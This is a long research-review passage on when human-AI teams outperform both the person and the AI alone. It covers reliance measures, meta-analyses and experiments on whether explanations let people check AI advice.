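Whether a person and an AI will make a good team depends partly on how often the person is right when the AI is wrong, which their separate accuracies don't determine. Suppose the AI is right 80 percent of the time and the person 66 percent. With perfect checking, the team is right 80 percent of the time if the person is right only where the AI is also right, and 100 percent if the person is right wherever the AI is wrong.

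Campagner and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem of Peng and colleagues as showing that synergy is generally impossible for rules that use only each member's overall accuracy. The theorem also covers rules that use calibrated probabilities for each case, but it shows only that such rules cannot guarantee synergy.

The proof starts with a rule that does not always follow the same member. Such a rule must overrule each member at some combination of probabilities. For each member, Peng and colleagues build a set of cases in which overruling that member is a mistake, while keeping everyone's probabilities calibrated. Mixing these sets produces a setting in which the rule does worse than every member. They say that combining judgments can succeed when there are records of how the members' errors are related, or when the members' judgments are independent.

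Berger and colleagues try to preserve independence with a procedure that catches errors without anyone checking the AI's advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This is a majority vote, one of the rules that Peng and colleagues prove can fail. Yet in simulations on all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing the AI's advice to one person, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, the second person sided with the AI 71 percent of the time, about twice the rate at which people shown the advice changed their minds. The procedure needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

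Independence also matters when a person weighs the AI's opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 percent of sick patients and 1 percent of healthy ones. One flag means a 6.5 percent chance of disease, and two flags based on independent evidence raise it to 83 percent. But if the AI repeats the doctor's reading of the same scan, the chance remains 6.5 percent, and a doctor who overlooks the overlap counts the same evidence twice.

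Amin and colleagues call this error correlation neglect. In their mathematical model, a weak AI whose information largely overlaps with the person's can make the person's decisions worse. If the AI keeps improving but people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually outperforms the person and AI together, however much their information overlaps.

### Relying too much and relying in the wrong cases

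The rates *t* and *f* measure what Fok and Weld call outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right. Avery and Blake both rely perfectly by this standard, yet their teams score 82 and 55 percent. Someone who rejects a wrong answer and then chooses a different wrong answer also counts as relying appropriately.

Fok and Weld prefer a standard they call strategy-graded reliance, in which people rely on whichever is more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. Aiming for this standard does not guarantee complementary performance, because people may misjudge which is more likely to be right.

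Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the idea of strategy-graded reliance into a measurement. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses the better answer in each case. The shortfall has two parts:

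- Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. It is the difference between the ideal score and the best score possible at the person's actual reliance level.
- Discrimination loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. It is the difference between the best score possible at that reliance level and the person's actual score.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions, with the AI right on 60 and the person on 40, and the available information is enough to tell who is right each time. Someone who always follows the AI gets 60 right. The ideal decision-maker would follow it only 60 times, so the 40 mistakes are all reliance loss. A second person also follows the AI 60 times, but 40 times when it is right and 20 times when it is wrong. This person gets 60 right too, but follows the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker, so the 40 mistakes are all discrimination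 loss. Telling the second person to trust the AI more or less would not address the problem.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to the logic problems in Gagan Bansal's experiment. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, even the ideal decision-maker scored only slightly above the AI alone, because people's own judgments added little to the AI's. That experiment was therefore very unlikely to produce complementary performance with any kind of explanation.

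The size of the discrimination loss depends on how researchers define the ideal decision-maker. When every case is unique, as with written questions, the calculation can give this decision-maker hindsight, in which case some of the loss reflects knowledge that no participant could have had. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which limits this problem.

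Berger and colleagues separate the same two faults with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people distinguish signals and how readily they respond. Which fault matters more depends on the task. On hotel reviews, where people were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, simply accepting more advice would have helped greatly. On book reviews, where both were right more than 80 percent of the time, people mainly needed to get much better at telling right advice from wrong.

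### Acceptance rates do not show whether people check

None of these models can show whether people check the advice. A person might accept 95 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones by reading a proof each time, by knowing which topics the AI handles badly, or by following the AI whenever it seems confident. The formula gives the same accuracy in all three cases, but the rates may change for different reasons. For example, an AI that sounds confident when it is wrong would mislead the person who relies on its confidence, but perhaps not the one who reads proofs.

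In the first round of the fact-checking experiment, participants reported using outside sources before deciding on 63.7 percent of the statements, and they clicked the search link provided for 36 percent. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of one half, as expected if people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit. Acceptance rates measured with one AI may therefore not hold for a more confident one.

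Consulting a source does not always establish whether a statement is true, and people may feel sure without consulting any. Participants were wrong about 29 percent of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16 percent of those they rated as certainly true. Those who had not used outside sources were especially overconfident.

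## Comparisons across many published studies

If human-AI teams outperform both the person and the AI working alone mainly when the person can check the AI's advice, then in most published experiments where teams succeeded, the person should have been able to check it. Fok and Weld looked for this pattern in 29 study-task combinations from 25 papers. For each, they recorded whether the AI's explanation let the person verify its advice and whether the team showed complementary performance.

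| Explanation allowed checking | Team beat both members | Entries | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Predicting reoffending or pretrial outcomes (4), income (3), stock prices, apartment prices, loan outcomes, forest cover and the fat content of food; spotting fake reviews (2), toxic comments and fraud; classifying images (2); verifying kitchen policies; treating sepsis; multiple-choice questions on long documents |
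| No | Yes, but also without explanations | 3 | Judging the sentiment of reviews; logical reasoning; classifying images |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Quiz trivia; questions answered from Wikipedia; mazes; multiple-choice questions on many subjects; multiple-choice questions on long texts |

No team with a checkable explanation failed. If the five "checkable" labels were assigned at random, the chance of all five going to the five clear successes would be about 1 in 119,000. If the three teams in the middle row also count as successes, the chance of all five going to successful teams would be about 1 in 2,100. Luck is therefore a poor explanation of the pattern. The serious doubts are about how Fok and Weld assigned the labels and what else differed between the studies.

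Fok and Weld set the three middle entries apart because people in those studies also outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. Two of the entries come from Bansal's experiment. In the other, by Taesiri and colleagues, the AI explained how it classified an image by showing similar images. All three results are compatible with the claim about explanations but count against the broader claim about advice. The table also doesn't show whether the five teams with checkable explanations would have succeeded without them.

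### Weaknesses of the table

Fok and Weld chose their labels after the results had been published, but they do not describe how they chose them. They give no written rule for what counts as enabling verification and mention no independent coder.

Two entries that involve multiple-choice questions on long texts, with written reasons for the answers, show why this matters. Fok and Weld label the reasons uncheckable in the study by Parrish and colleagues, where the team failed, and checkable in the one by Bowman and colleagues, where it succeeded. Bowman's participants could converse with the AI, which may justify the different labels. But a coder who did not know the results might have labelled the reasons checkable in both studies, and the table would then contain a failure that the theory does not predict.

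The studies also differ in ways other than checkability. Of the 21 failures, 17 used feature-importance explanations and two used attribution maps, which highlight influential parts of an image. None of the five successes used either. Four used written reasons and the maze study used a drawn path, so we cannot use the table to separate the effect of checking from other effects of replacing highlighted features with words. Only seven entries used written reasons (four successes, two failures and Bansal's logic task), which is too few to draw a conclusion.

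The table does not list how accurate the people and the AI were. Four of the failures come from studies in which the AI was much more accurate than people, according to Fok and Weld themselves. Those human-AI teams might have failed to beat the AI alone even with better explanations.

All the studies date from 2023 or earlier, and most tested systems that classified a case or predicted a number. Current models can give a source or a worked solution with their answer, so people may be able to check more of their advice. They also make fewer mistakes on many tasks, which leaves people less to correct. The table cannot show the net effect of these two changes.

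### What a better test would look like

Blind coding would keep knowledge of the results from biasing ratings of verifiability. Several coders would read about each study's task, on-screen display and explanation without seeing the outcome, rate how hard it would be for a typical participant to check an answer, and report how often they agreed. If their ratings still predicted which teams succeeded, hindsight could not be the reason, though other differences between the tasks might be.

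A preregistered prediction would be a stronger test. Researchers would publish the label and the expected result before running the experiment, and could vary the explanation while keeping the task and the AI the same. Fok and Weld's conjecture about the maze with three exits is well suited to this. If the human-AI team failed to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, even with all three paths drawn, that would count against their prediction. A success would be harder to interpret, because the three paths are not a full check.

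Guo and colleagues offer a measure that could replace some of the coders' judgement. They calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from knowing the details of each case rather than only how common each outcome is. They then measure how much of this gain people achieve without the explanation, and how much showing the explanation improves their actual decisions.

In an example built from hospital records and chest X-rays, the details of the case improved the ideal decision-maker's score by about 25 percent. Four common kinds of explanation, shown without the case itself, left out most of this useful information.

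This method could show which of Fok and Weld's 21 failures are informative. If even an ideal decision-maker gains little from the case details, no explanation could have helped much, so the failure is not evidence about checking. But this gain measures only the value of the information, and a drawn path helps mainly by saving effort.

### The average across 106 experiments

Fok and Weld do not explain how they chose their studies. Vaccaro and colleagues registered their selection rules in advance and searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A paper qualified only if it gave enough data to compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, or effects, because many experiments tested several conditions. Both collections include Bansal's experiment, so they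 are not independent evidence.

To combine results on different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) / *s*

*s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary between participants, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. For synergy, the team's score is compared with that of the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower than the better of the two did alone. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

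| Experiments | Effects | *g* against the better member | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| With an explanation | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| Without an explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |

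On average, the teams did worse than their better member but much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), so the typical result was augmentation without synergy. The results varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues attribute about 98 percent of the variation in the synergy results to something other than sampling error. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to any particular task.

In decision tasks, people chose among set options or gave a number. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text. The average for creation tasks is positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero, though it does differ significantly from the average for decision tasks. Both kinds include tasks with checkable results and tasks without, so this difference does not isolate the effect of checkability. Among decision tasks, people can check the solution to a maze with four possible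 exits but not a prediction of reoffending. Among creation tasks, a programmer can test translated code, but nobody can test a summary in the same way.

### Why explanations made no average difference

Explanations barely changed the average, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fok and Weld's theory predicts this result if most of the explanations did not let people check the answer, but the same result would be expected if explanations never helped, even checkable ones. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded only whether participants saw an explanation, so their analysis cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

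The benefit of a useful minority of explanations could easily be undetectable in such an average. Suppose one explanation in ten let people check the AI's advice and raised *g* by 0.5, while the rest had no effect. The average would rise by only 0.05, but the estimate for experiments with explanations is uncertain by almost 0.2 in either direction.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of explainable AI, compared people who had AI support to people who had none, and support with explanations to support without them. People did better with support, but explanations added little. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. None of these comparisons is with the AI alone, so they concern only augmentation. Even for augmentation, the type of explanation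 is a poor substitute for checkability, as the examples of Einstein's birthplace and the film review illustrate.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined Vaccaro's 74 papers to see whether participants received outcome feedback, usually by learning the correct answer after each case. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

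Among experiments with explanations, average synergy was −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with feedback. The 95 percent interval for the positive figure runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true average could be zero. The estimated difference between the two groups was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Among experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn to "verify the AI's reliability". In this report's terms, that is learning when to trust the AI, as photographers do with automatic exposure, rather than checking a particular answer. If the gains arose this way, they are evidence that a team can outperform both the person and the AI without checking individual answers.

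The evidence for this is thin. The positive average is based on 24 effects, and only four of the ten studies with feedback also had explanations. In one of those four, Bansal's, teams outperformed both the human and the AI working alone even without explanations. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed Bansal's data and found that participants differed greatly in how readily they deferred to the AI, so the average may describe few of them well. No study in the collection randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways.

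### Results with generative AI

Most of the systems in Vaccaro's collection were not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) extended the work to generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, select them and extract the data. By October 2026 the agents had found 420 eligible papers with 1,955 effects. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), and human-AI teams again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95 percent interval −0.52 to −0.18).

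The synergy figure is based on 171 effects from 54 experiments, because fewer than one effect in ten came with a score for the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20. The human audits covered only 30 papers at each stage. A separate AI auditor found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in a sample of 30. Errors in extracting numbers therefore look like a smaller concern than which researchers chose to test the AI alone.

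In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found hints that synergy was improving over time. It averaged −0.56 in studies published in 2020 and 0.11 in those from the first half of 2023. The new average is not evidence that generative AI has continued this trend, but it is not evidence of a decline either, because the two collections contain different tasks and participants.

Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with greater augmentation. An explanation from a language model may contain evidence that people can check, or it may persuade them to accept advice from an AI that is usually right. Either would raise people's scores. A corresponding gain in synergy would have been more informative, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not report one. They also tested many features separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the associations may be due to chance.

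They link only one feature of the work process to greater synergy, a division of labour in which the person and the AI do different parts of the work. In an example by Hemmer and colleagues from the earlier collection, the AI classified the images on which it predicted it would do better than a person and passed the rest to people. Accuracy was 84 percent, compared with 67 percent for people alone and 75 percent for the AI alone. No one had to check the AI's answers. The combination did better because the AI could predict fairly well which images people would classify correctly.

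### Relative skill as a rival explanation

The largest contrast in Vaccaro's 2024 analysis was between teams in which the person performed better alone than the AI and teams in which the AI performed better alone. The clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues compared show the same pattern, with synergy only where clinicians were more accurate than the AI. Perhaps teams succeed when the person is the stronger member, and whether the AI's advice can be checked matters little.

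This explanation has better support across studies than Fok and Weld's. Coders can tell from the reported scores whether the person or the AI did better alone, so their expectations have little influence on the answer, and the contrast covers all 370 effects. However, part of the contrast is close to arithmetic, since a more accurate AI raises the score the team has to beat. A stronger AI can therefore help people more and still make synergy harder to reach. In the 2024 data, augmentation was 0.74 where the AI was better alone and 0.40 where the person was.

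As a further reason, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This makes skill at the task hard to separate from the ability to check the AI's answers. Someone who knows birds can look at a photograph and see whether the AI's label is right, even without an explanation. People who did little better than guessing at spotting fake hotel reviews could not check the AI's verdict this way. When the person was better alone, this may therefore partly mean that they could check the AI's answers.

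Either explanation would also predict the difference between tasks based on numeric data and tasks based on images. On numeric data, the teams in the 2024 analysis did much worse than their better member (*g* = −1.08) and almost equally worse than the AI alone (*g* = −1.05), which implies that the AI was nearly always the better member. Predictions from figures, such as those of income or apartment prices in Fok and Weld's table, are also hard to check. On images, where people can often judge for themselves, teams did better than the AI alone (*g* = 0.69) and about as well as their better member (*g* = 0.07).

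Low human skill also limits methods that don't require people to check the AI's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared AI advice accompanied by explanations with their own procedure, which asks a second person whenever the first disagrees with the AI. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse only on fake hotel reviews, where the second person's judgment was only slightly more accurate than chance.

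Relative skill does not explain every result. In Riedl and Weidmann's analysis of conversations about mathematics, physics and moral questions, people alone answered 55.5 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71 percent. Together they did better than GPT-4o alone, even though the AI was the stronger partner. Many answers in mathematics and physics can be checked, which would support Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability, but participants could also question the AI and work through the problem with it, which may also explain the gain.

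Separating the two explanations requires tasks for which they predict different results. One example is a large maze, which an AI could solve far more reliably than a hurried person, though the person could still check the AI's answer by following the drawn path. If relative skill is what matters, the team should do worse than the AI alone, and if checking is what matters, it should do better, provided the AI makes some mistakes that people can correct. The opposite case is a forecast on which experienced people are more accurate than the AI but cannot check its prediction before the event. None of the meta-analyses sorts its experiments this way, but Vaccaro and colleagues have published their 2024 data, so other researchers could add checkability ratings.

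## Experiments with explanations that cannot settle the answer

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the experiment that Riedl and Weidmann later reanalysed, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) kept relative skill from deciding the result by giving people an AI about as accurate as they were. The researchers had found eight earlier studies in which explanations raised people's scores, on tasks from pricing houses to spotting fake reviews. In all eight, the AI alone did better than the team, so participants would have scored higher by accepting every AI answer. These studies therefore provide little evidence about whether explanations help people catch errors.

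Bansal and colleagues recruited participants online and gave each person one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, or answering four-option logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In pilot studies, they measured how accurate people were without help, and they used questions on which their AI, a language model called RoBERTa, was about as accurate.

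| Task | Questions | People alone (pilot) | AI alone | Relative gain from seeing the AI's answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 87% | 84% | 9% |
| Book reviews | 50 | 85% | 84% | 2% |
| LSAT logic | 20 | 67% | 65% | 20% |

The last column compares groups in the main experiment, which had about 100 people in each condition. On the beer reviews, for example, people alone scored 82 percent and people with the AI's answer and confidence score 89 percent. Other groups also saw an explanation, in one of three forms:

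- an explanation of the AI's preferred answer only
- explanations of its two most likely answers
- an adaptive version, which explained the second answer only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold.

For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that LIME, a standard method, identified as influential. Some participants in the adaptive condition instead saw phrases that one of the researchers had picked. For the logic questions, the explanation was an argument of at most two sentences. The researchers condensed the arguments for right answers from a test preparation book and wrote similar ones for the wrong options, so participants read a competent argument for a wrong answer when the AI was wrong.

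Every group with the AI's help scored higher than people alone and the AI alone. No form of explanation did significantly better than the confidence score by itself, and phrases picked by a researcher did no better than those picked by LIME. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

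The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its preferred answer did about 5 percent better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that these obvious mistakes made them wary. One participant reported giving up on the advice after getting two answers wrong by following it.

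### Whether people were checking the text

The human-AI teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, although none of the explanations could prove an answer. But the reviews and logic questions were on the screen, and most people could work out most of the answers by reading them. Participants may have checked the AI's advice against the text without needing an explanation.

Bansal and colleagues coded 409 participants' accounts of how they had used the AI. A quarter said they made up their own minds before looking at its answer, and 22 percent mostly ignored the AI. Of those who had seen explanations, only 5 percent mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning, while more used the highlights to read faster.

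In Riedl and Weidmann's reanalysis, wrong advice lowered accuracy on every item, so reading the text was not an effective check. People could check the advice against the text, but those who received advice used the text less well than those who had only the text.

The confidence score offers a simpler explanation of the gains. In each set of reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Someone who accepted its answers on the other 25 would get 24 right. If they then judged the remaining beer reviews alone, with the 82 percent accuracy of unaided people, they would score about 89 percent overall, the same as the group shown confidence scores. A team could therefore reach this score without checking any of the AI's answers, assuming that the reviews the AI found hard were no harder than usual for people. Only 24 of the 409 participants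 described following a confidence threshold, so most may have done something less systematic.

Fok and Weld, who both co-authored the experiment, limit their claim to what explanations add. Guo and colleagues compared the review data with an experiment on detecting deceptive text and found that tasks differ substantially in how much explanations can add. They recommend testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what those people lack.

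### Predicting what someone will do

Reading a defendant's file more carefully cannot establish whether they will miss a court date. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 lay people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested or miss court before trial, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant gave a probability for 40 cases, in steps of 10 percentage points. Most also saw a statistical risk tool's prediction, and some saw which factors had notably raised or lowered it.

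Each prediction scored 1 − (*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The last column of the table is calculated from how often the events occurred in the 300 cases used for each task.

| | People alone | With the tool's prediction | Predicting first, then revising | Tool alone | Answering "30%" every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
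| Pretrial release | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.782 | 0.803 | 0.781 |
| Loans | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.806 |

No arrangement performed as well as the tool alone, and adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the prediction alone. The last column shows that, on the pretrial cases, people who revised their own prediction after seeing the tool's did about as well as someone who predicted 30 percent for every defendant.

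Participants could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the tool's in any condition. When they saw the prediction alone and it was higher than unaided people's estimates, they moved about halfway towards it for Black defendants but only about an eighth of the way for white defendants. Judges and loan officers may behave differently from these participants.

Another group learned the outcome after every case, which lowered accuracy compared with seeing the tool's prediction alone. Many participants began predicting 0 or 100 percent, as if each case had a knowable answer. This complicates Berger and colleagues' suggestion that feedback helps people learn when to trust an AI, because one chance outcome is very weak evidence of whether a prediction of 30 percent was sound.

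Other experiments from this period had similar results. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), no type of explanation made teams better or worse at predicting reoffending. Interactive explanations did not make participants less likely to accept wrong predictions, although they did make participants more likely to find the AI useful on two of the three tasks. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) reports that people could to some extent tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that explanations did not significantly change this.

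### Similar images

An explanation can also supply cases to compare with the current one. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested such explanations with photographs of birds and everyday objects. Fok and Weld's table lists this image study under Taesiri's name. Participants saw a photograph and the AI's label for it, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw up to five similar photographs from the AI's training data. In the most detailed version, boxes marked which parts of those photographs the AI had matched to the new one.

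Half of the labels in the test were wrong. The table gives the results for birds, with about 60 people in each group. The figure for accepting right labels with similar photographs is calculated from the other two in its row.

| Shown with the label | Accepted right labels | Rejected wrong labels | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Also similar photographs | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
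| Also similar photographs with matched parts | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

Showing people only similar photographs made them trust the AI's label more, whether or not it was right. When boxes also marked the matched parts, people caught more errors but rejected more correct labels. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happened because these explanations showed more varied photographs and some boxes revealed that the AI was comparing bits of background.

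This version did better partly because half of the labels were wrong, whereas the AI's real accuracy on birds was about 85 to 87 percent. If people accepted correct labels and rejected wrong ones at the same rates in ordinary use, they would be right about 81 percent of the time when shown matched parts and about 84 percent when shown only confidence, both below the AI's own accuracy.

The study did find complementary performance when the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people judged the rest. On everyday objects, this split added about 2.5 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, both without explanations and with matched parts. On birds, it added 0.1 points without explanations and 0.8 with matched parts. People judging everyday objects were most accurate without any explanation, but the groups are hard to compare because each saw a different classifier's labels and mistakes.

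### Intuition as a way to catch errors

The bird experiment suggests that an explanation can expose an error without proving any answer. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) offer an account of how people use explanations this way. They asked 26 people, most of whom had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning, to think aloud while using an AI. Half predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed which of five professions an online biography described.

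Participants first judged 16 cases alone and then judged the same cases with the AI, which was right on ten of them. The AI gave a feature-importance explanation for half the cases. For the other half, it showed the two most similar cases from its training data, with its prediction and the true answer for each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | With influential features | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
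| Income | 61.1% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 62.5% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of intuition that led participants to overrule the AI. Some participants had a strong view of the answer. One knew that truck drivers can earn a good deal and ignored a prediction to the contrary. Others had a view about the features. One noticed that the AI had picked up the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", and doubted that the person was a professor. The third kind concerned the AI's limits and arose mostly when participants saw that the AI had been wrong about similar people.

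By a count from the published results, that last signal appeared only when the AI was wrong. The AI had misjudged both similar cases in 23 of the 78 instances where it was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. Participants gave the right answer in 20 of those 23 instances, but in only 14 of the 55 where the AI was wrong without this warning.

Displays of influential features gave no comparably clear warning and seemed to interrupt people's own thinking. One participant said the highlighted words made them "think less". When the AI was wrong, more than half of the participants who had been right alone switched to its answer or another wrong one after seeing influential features. These people were thinking aloud and paying attention, so laziness alone does not explain overreliance.

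Only 13 people took part in each task, and Chen and colleagues treat the results as exploratory. On the biographies, the lead over the AI with similar cases is slightly less than two standard errors. Similar cases also do not always help. An experiment by Wang and Yin found no advantage for them, but Chen and colleagues point out that it showed only cases the AI had judged correctly, so participants could not see where the AI tends to fail.

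### Telling the two accounts apart

Chen's result is some evidence against the view of Fok and Weld, who doubt that explanations help much unless people can use them to check the AI's answer. The two similar cases helped participants see where the AI tends to err, but they do not prove what the person in question earns.

The income task blurs the distinction, however, because it has only two answers, so anyone who discovers that "above $50,000" is wrong also knows the right answer. With five professions, ruling one out leaves four to choose from. An experiment could test how explanations help by keeping the cases the same and varying the number of options. If explanations help by exposing errors, their benefit should shrink as options are added, because people then have to find the right answer unaided. If they help by confirming right answers, the benefit should depend much less on the number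 of options.

Researchers could also vary what participants know. Following a drawn path takes almost no special knowledge, whereas an intuition about pay requires some knowledge of jobs. Chen and colleagues expect people with little knowledge to benefit mainly from signs that the AI is unreliable. Their five least accurate participants improved from 43.8 to 52.5 percent accuracy when shown similar cases, but would have done better still by accepting every AI recommendation.

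A further test would give some participants the warning when the AI was right, by showing them similar cases it had gotten wrong. If they overruled it as often as before, they would be judging its reliability rather than checking its answer.

### Experiments with language models

These early experiments mostly used small classifiers whose explanations pointed to words, features or images. Language models can now generate fluent arguments for an answer, but several recent experiments have found the same pattern, in which people accept the advice more often without judging it better.

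*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four displays of advice from an AI that combined different kinds of input and was right 75 percent of the time. With the plainest display, people accepted 67.8 percent of right answers and 56.2 percent of wrong ones. With explanations and separate advice from each kind of input, they accepted 77.4 percent of right answers and 64.6 percent of wrong ones. The share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent because they accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right, not because they judged the advice better. Accepting all of it would have scored 75 percent.

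In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that participants probably could not check. High school graduates judged the answers that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, gave to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. The rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracies.

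| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Only the arguments on both sides clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers in this sample. The full reasoning led to similar overall accuracy, mainly because people accepted more right answers. With 25 people per group judging eight answers each, a difference of six or seven points in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

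Results can differ sharply between tasks even within one study. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to infer. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent when participants saw the AI's answer, and was 49 percent when they then saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

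Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, choosing questions so that the AI was right 60 percent of the time. People who saw only its answer scored 48.5 percent. Those who also saw the explanations written for Bansal's experiment scored 55.5 percent, and those who saw ChatGPT-5's own explanations scored 72.5 percent. This last group accepted more of the right answers than any other group. They also corrected 47.5 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 27.5 percent for people who saw only the answer.

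In the LSAT study, people using the AI did better than the AI alone, but no group worked without the AI, so the study does not establish complementary performance. The result also contradicts the view that written reasons only persuade. A reader can check an argument about a short passage against the passage, and a fuller argument may make a faulty step easier to find. If so, Fok and Weld's classification of Bansal's logic explanations as uncheckable may apply to those two-sentence arguments but not to written reasons in general. The study had only 20 people in each group, so the finding needs repeating.

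AI advice can help people make predictions that nobody can check at the time. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm chose which parts of a language model's analysis to show each person, which significantly improved people's accuracy in predicting both income and reoffending. On income, they did better than people working alone and than three other groups. This is augmentation, but the teams may still have done worse than the AI alone.

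## Experiments that make checking easier or harder

If people catch an AI's mistakes by checking its answers, they should catch more when checking takes less work. Testing this requires changing how much work checking takes while keeping the task and the AI the same. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this in five studies with 731 people in total, using the mazes with four possible exits.

### Accepting, checking or solving the maze alone

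Earlier researchers often explained overreliance as a bias, in which an explanation makes the AI look trustworthy or anchors the person on its answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. They use an idea from behavioural economics, that people weigh a strategy's likely reward against the effort it takes, often unconsciously. Someone with AI advice can accept it, check it, or ignore it and solve the task alone. Accepting it takes no effort but gives a wrong answer whenever the AI is wrong.

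An invented example shows how the choice can change. Suppose the AI is right 80 percent of the time and a person who solves a maze unaided is right 95 percent of the time. For a large maze, the effort of solving it feels as bad as losing 10 cents, and the effort of following a drawn path feels as bad as losing 1 cent. For a small maze, the amounts are 1 cent and half a cent. The table gives the average payoff in cents after subtracting these amounts for effort.

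| | Accept the advice | Solve the maze alone | Follow the path, and solve the maze if the path fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, 50 cents for a right answer | 40.0 | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| Small maze, 50 cents for a right answer | 40.0 | 46.5 | 48.8 |
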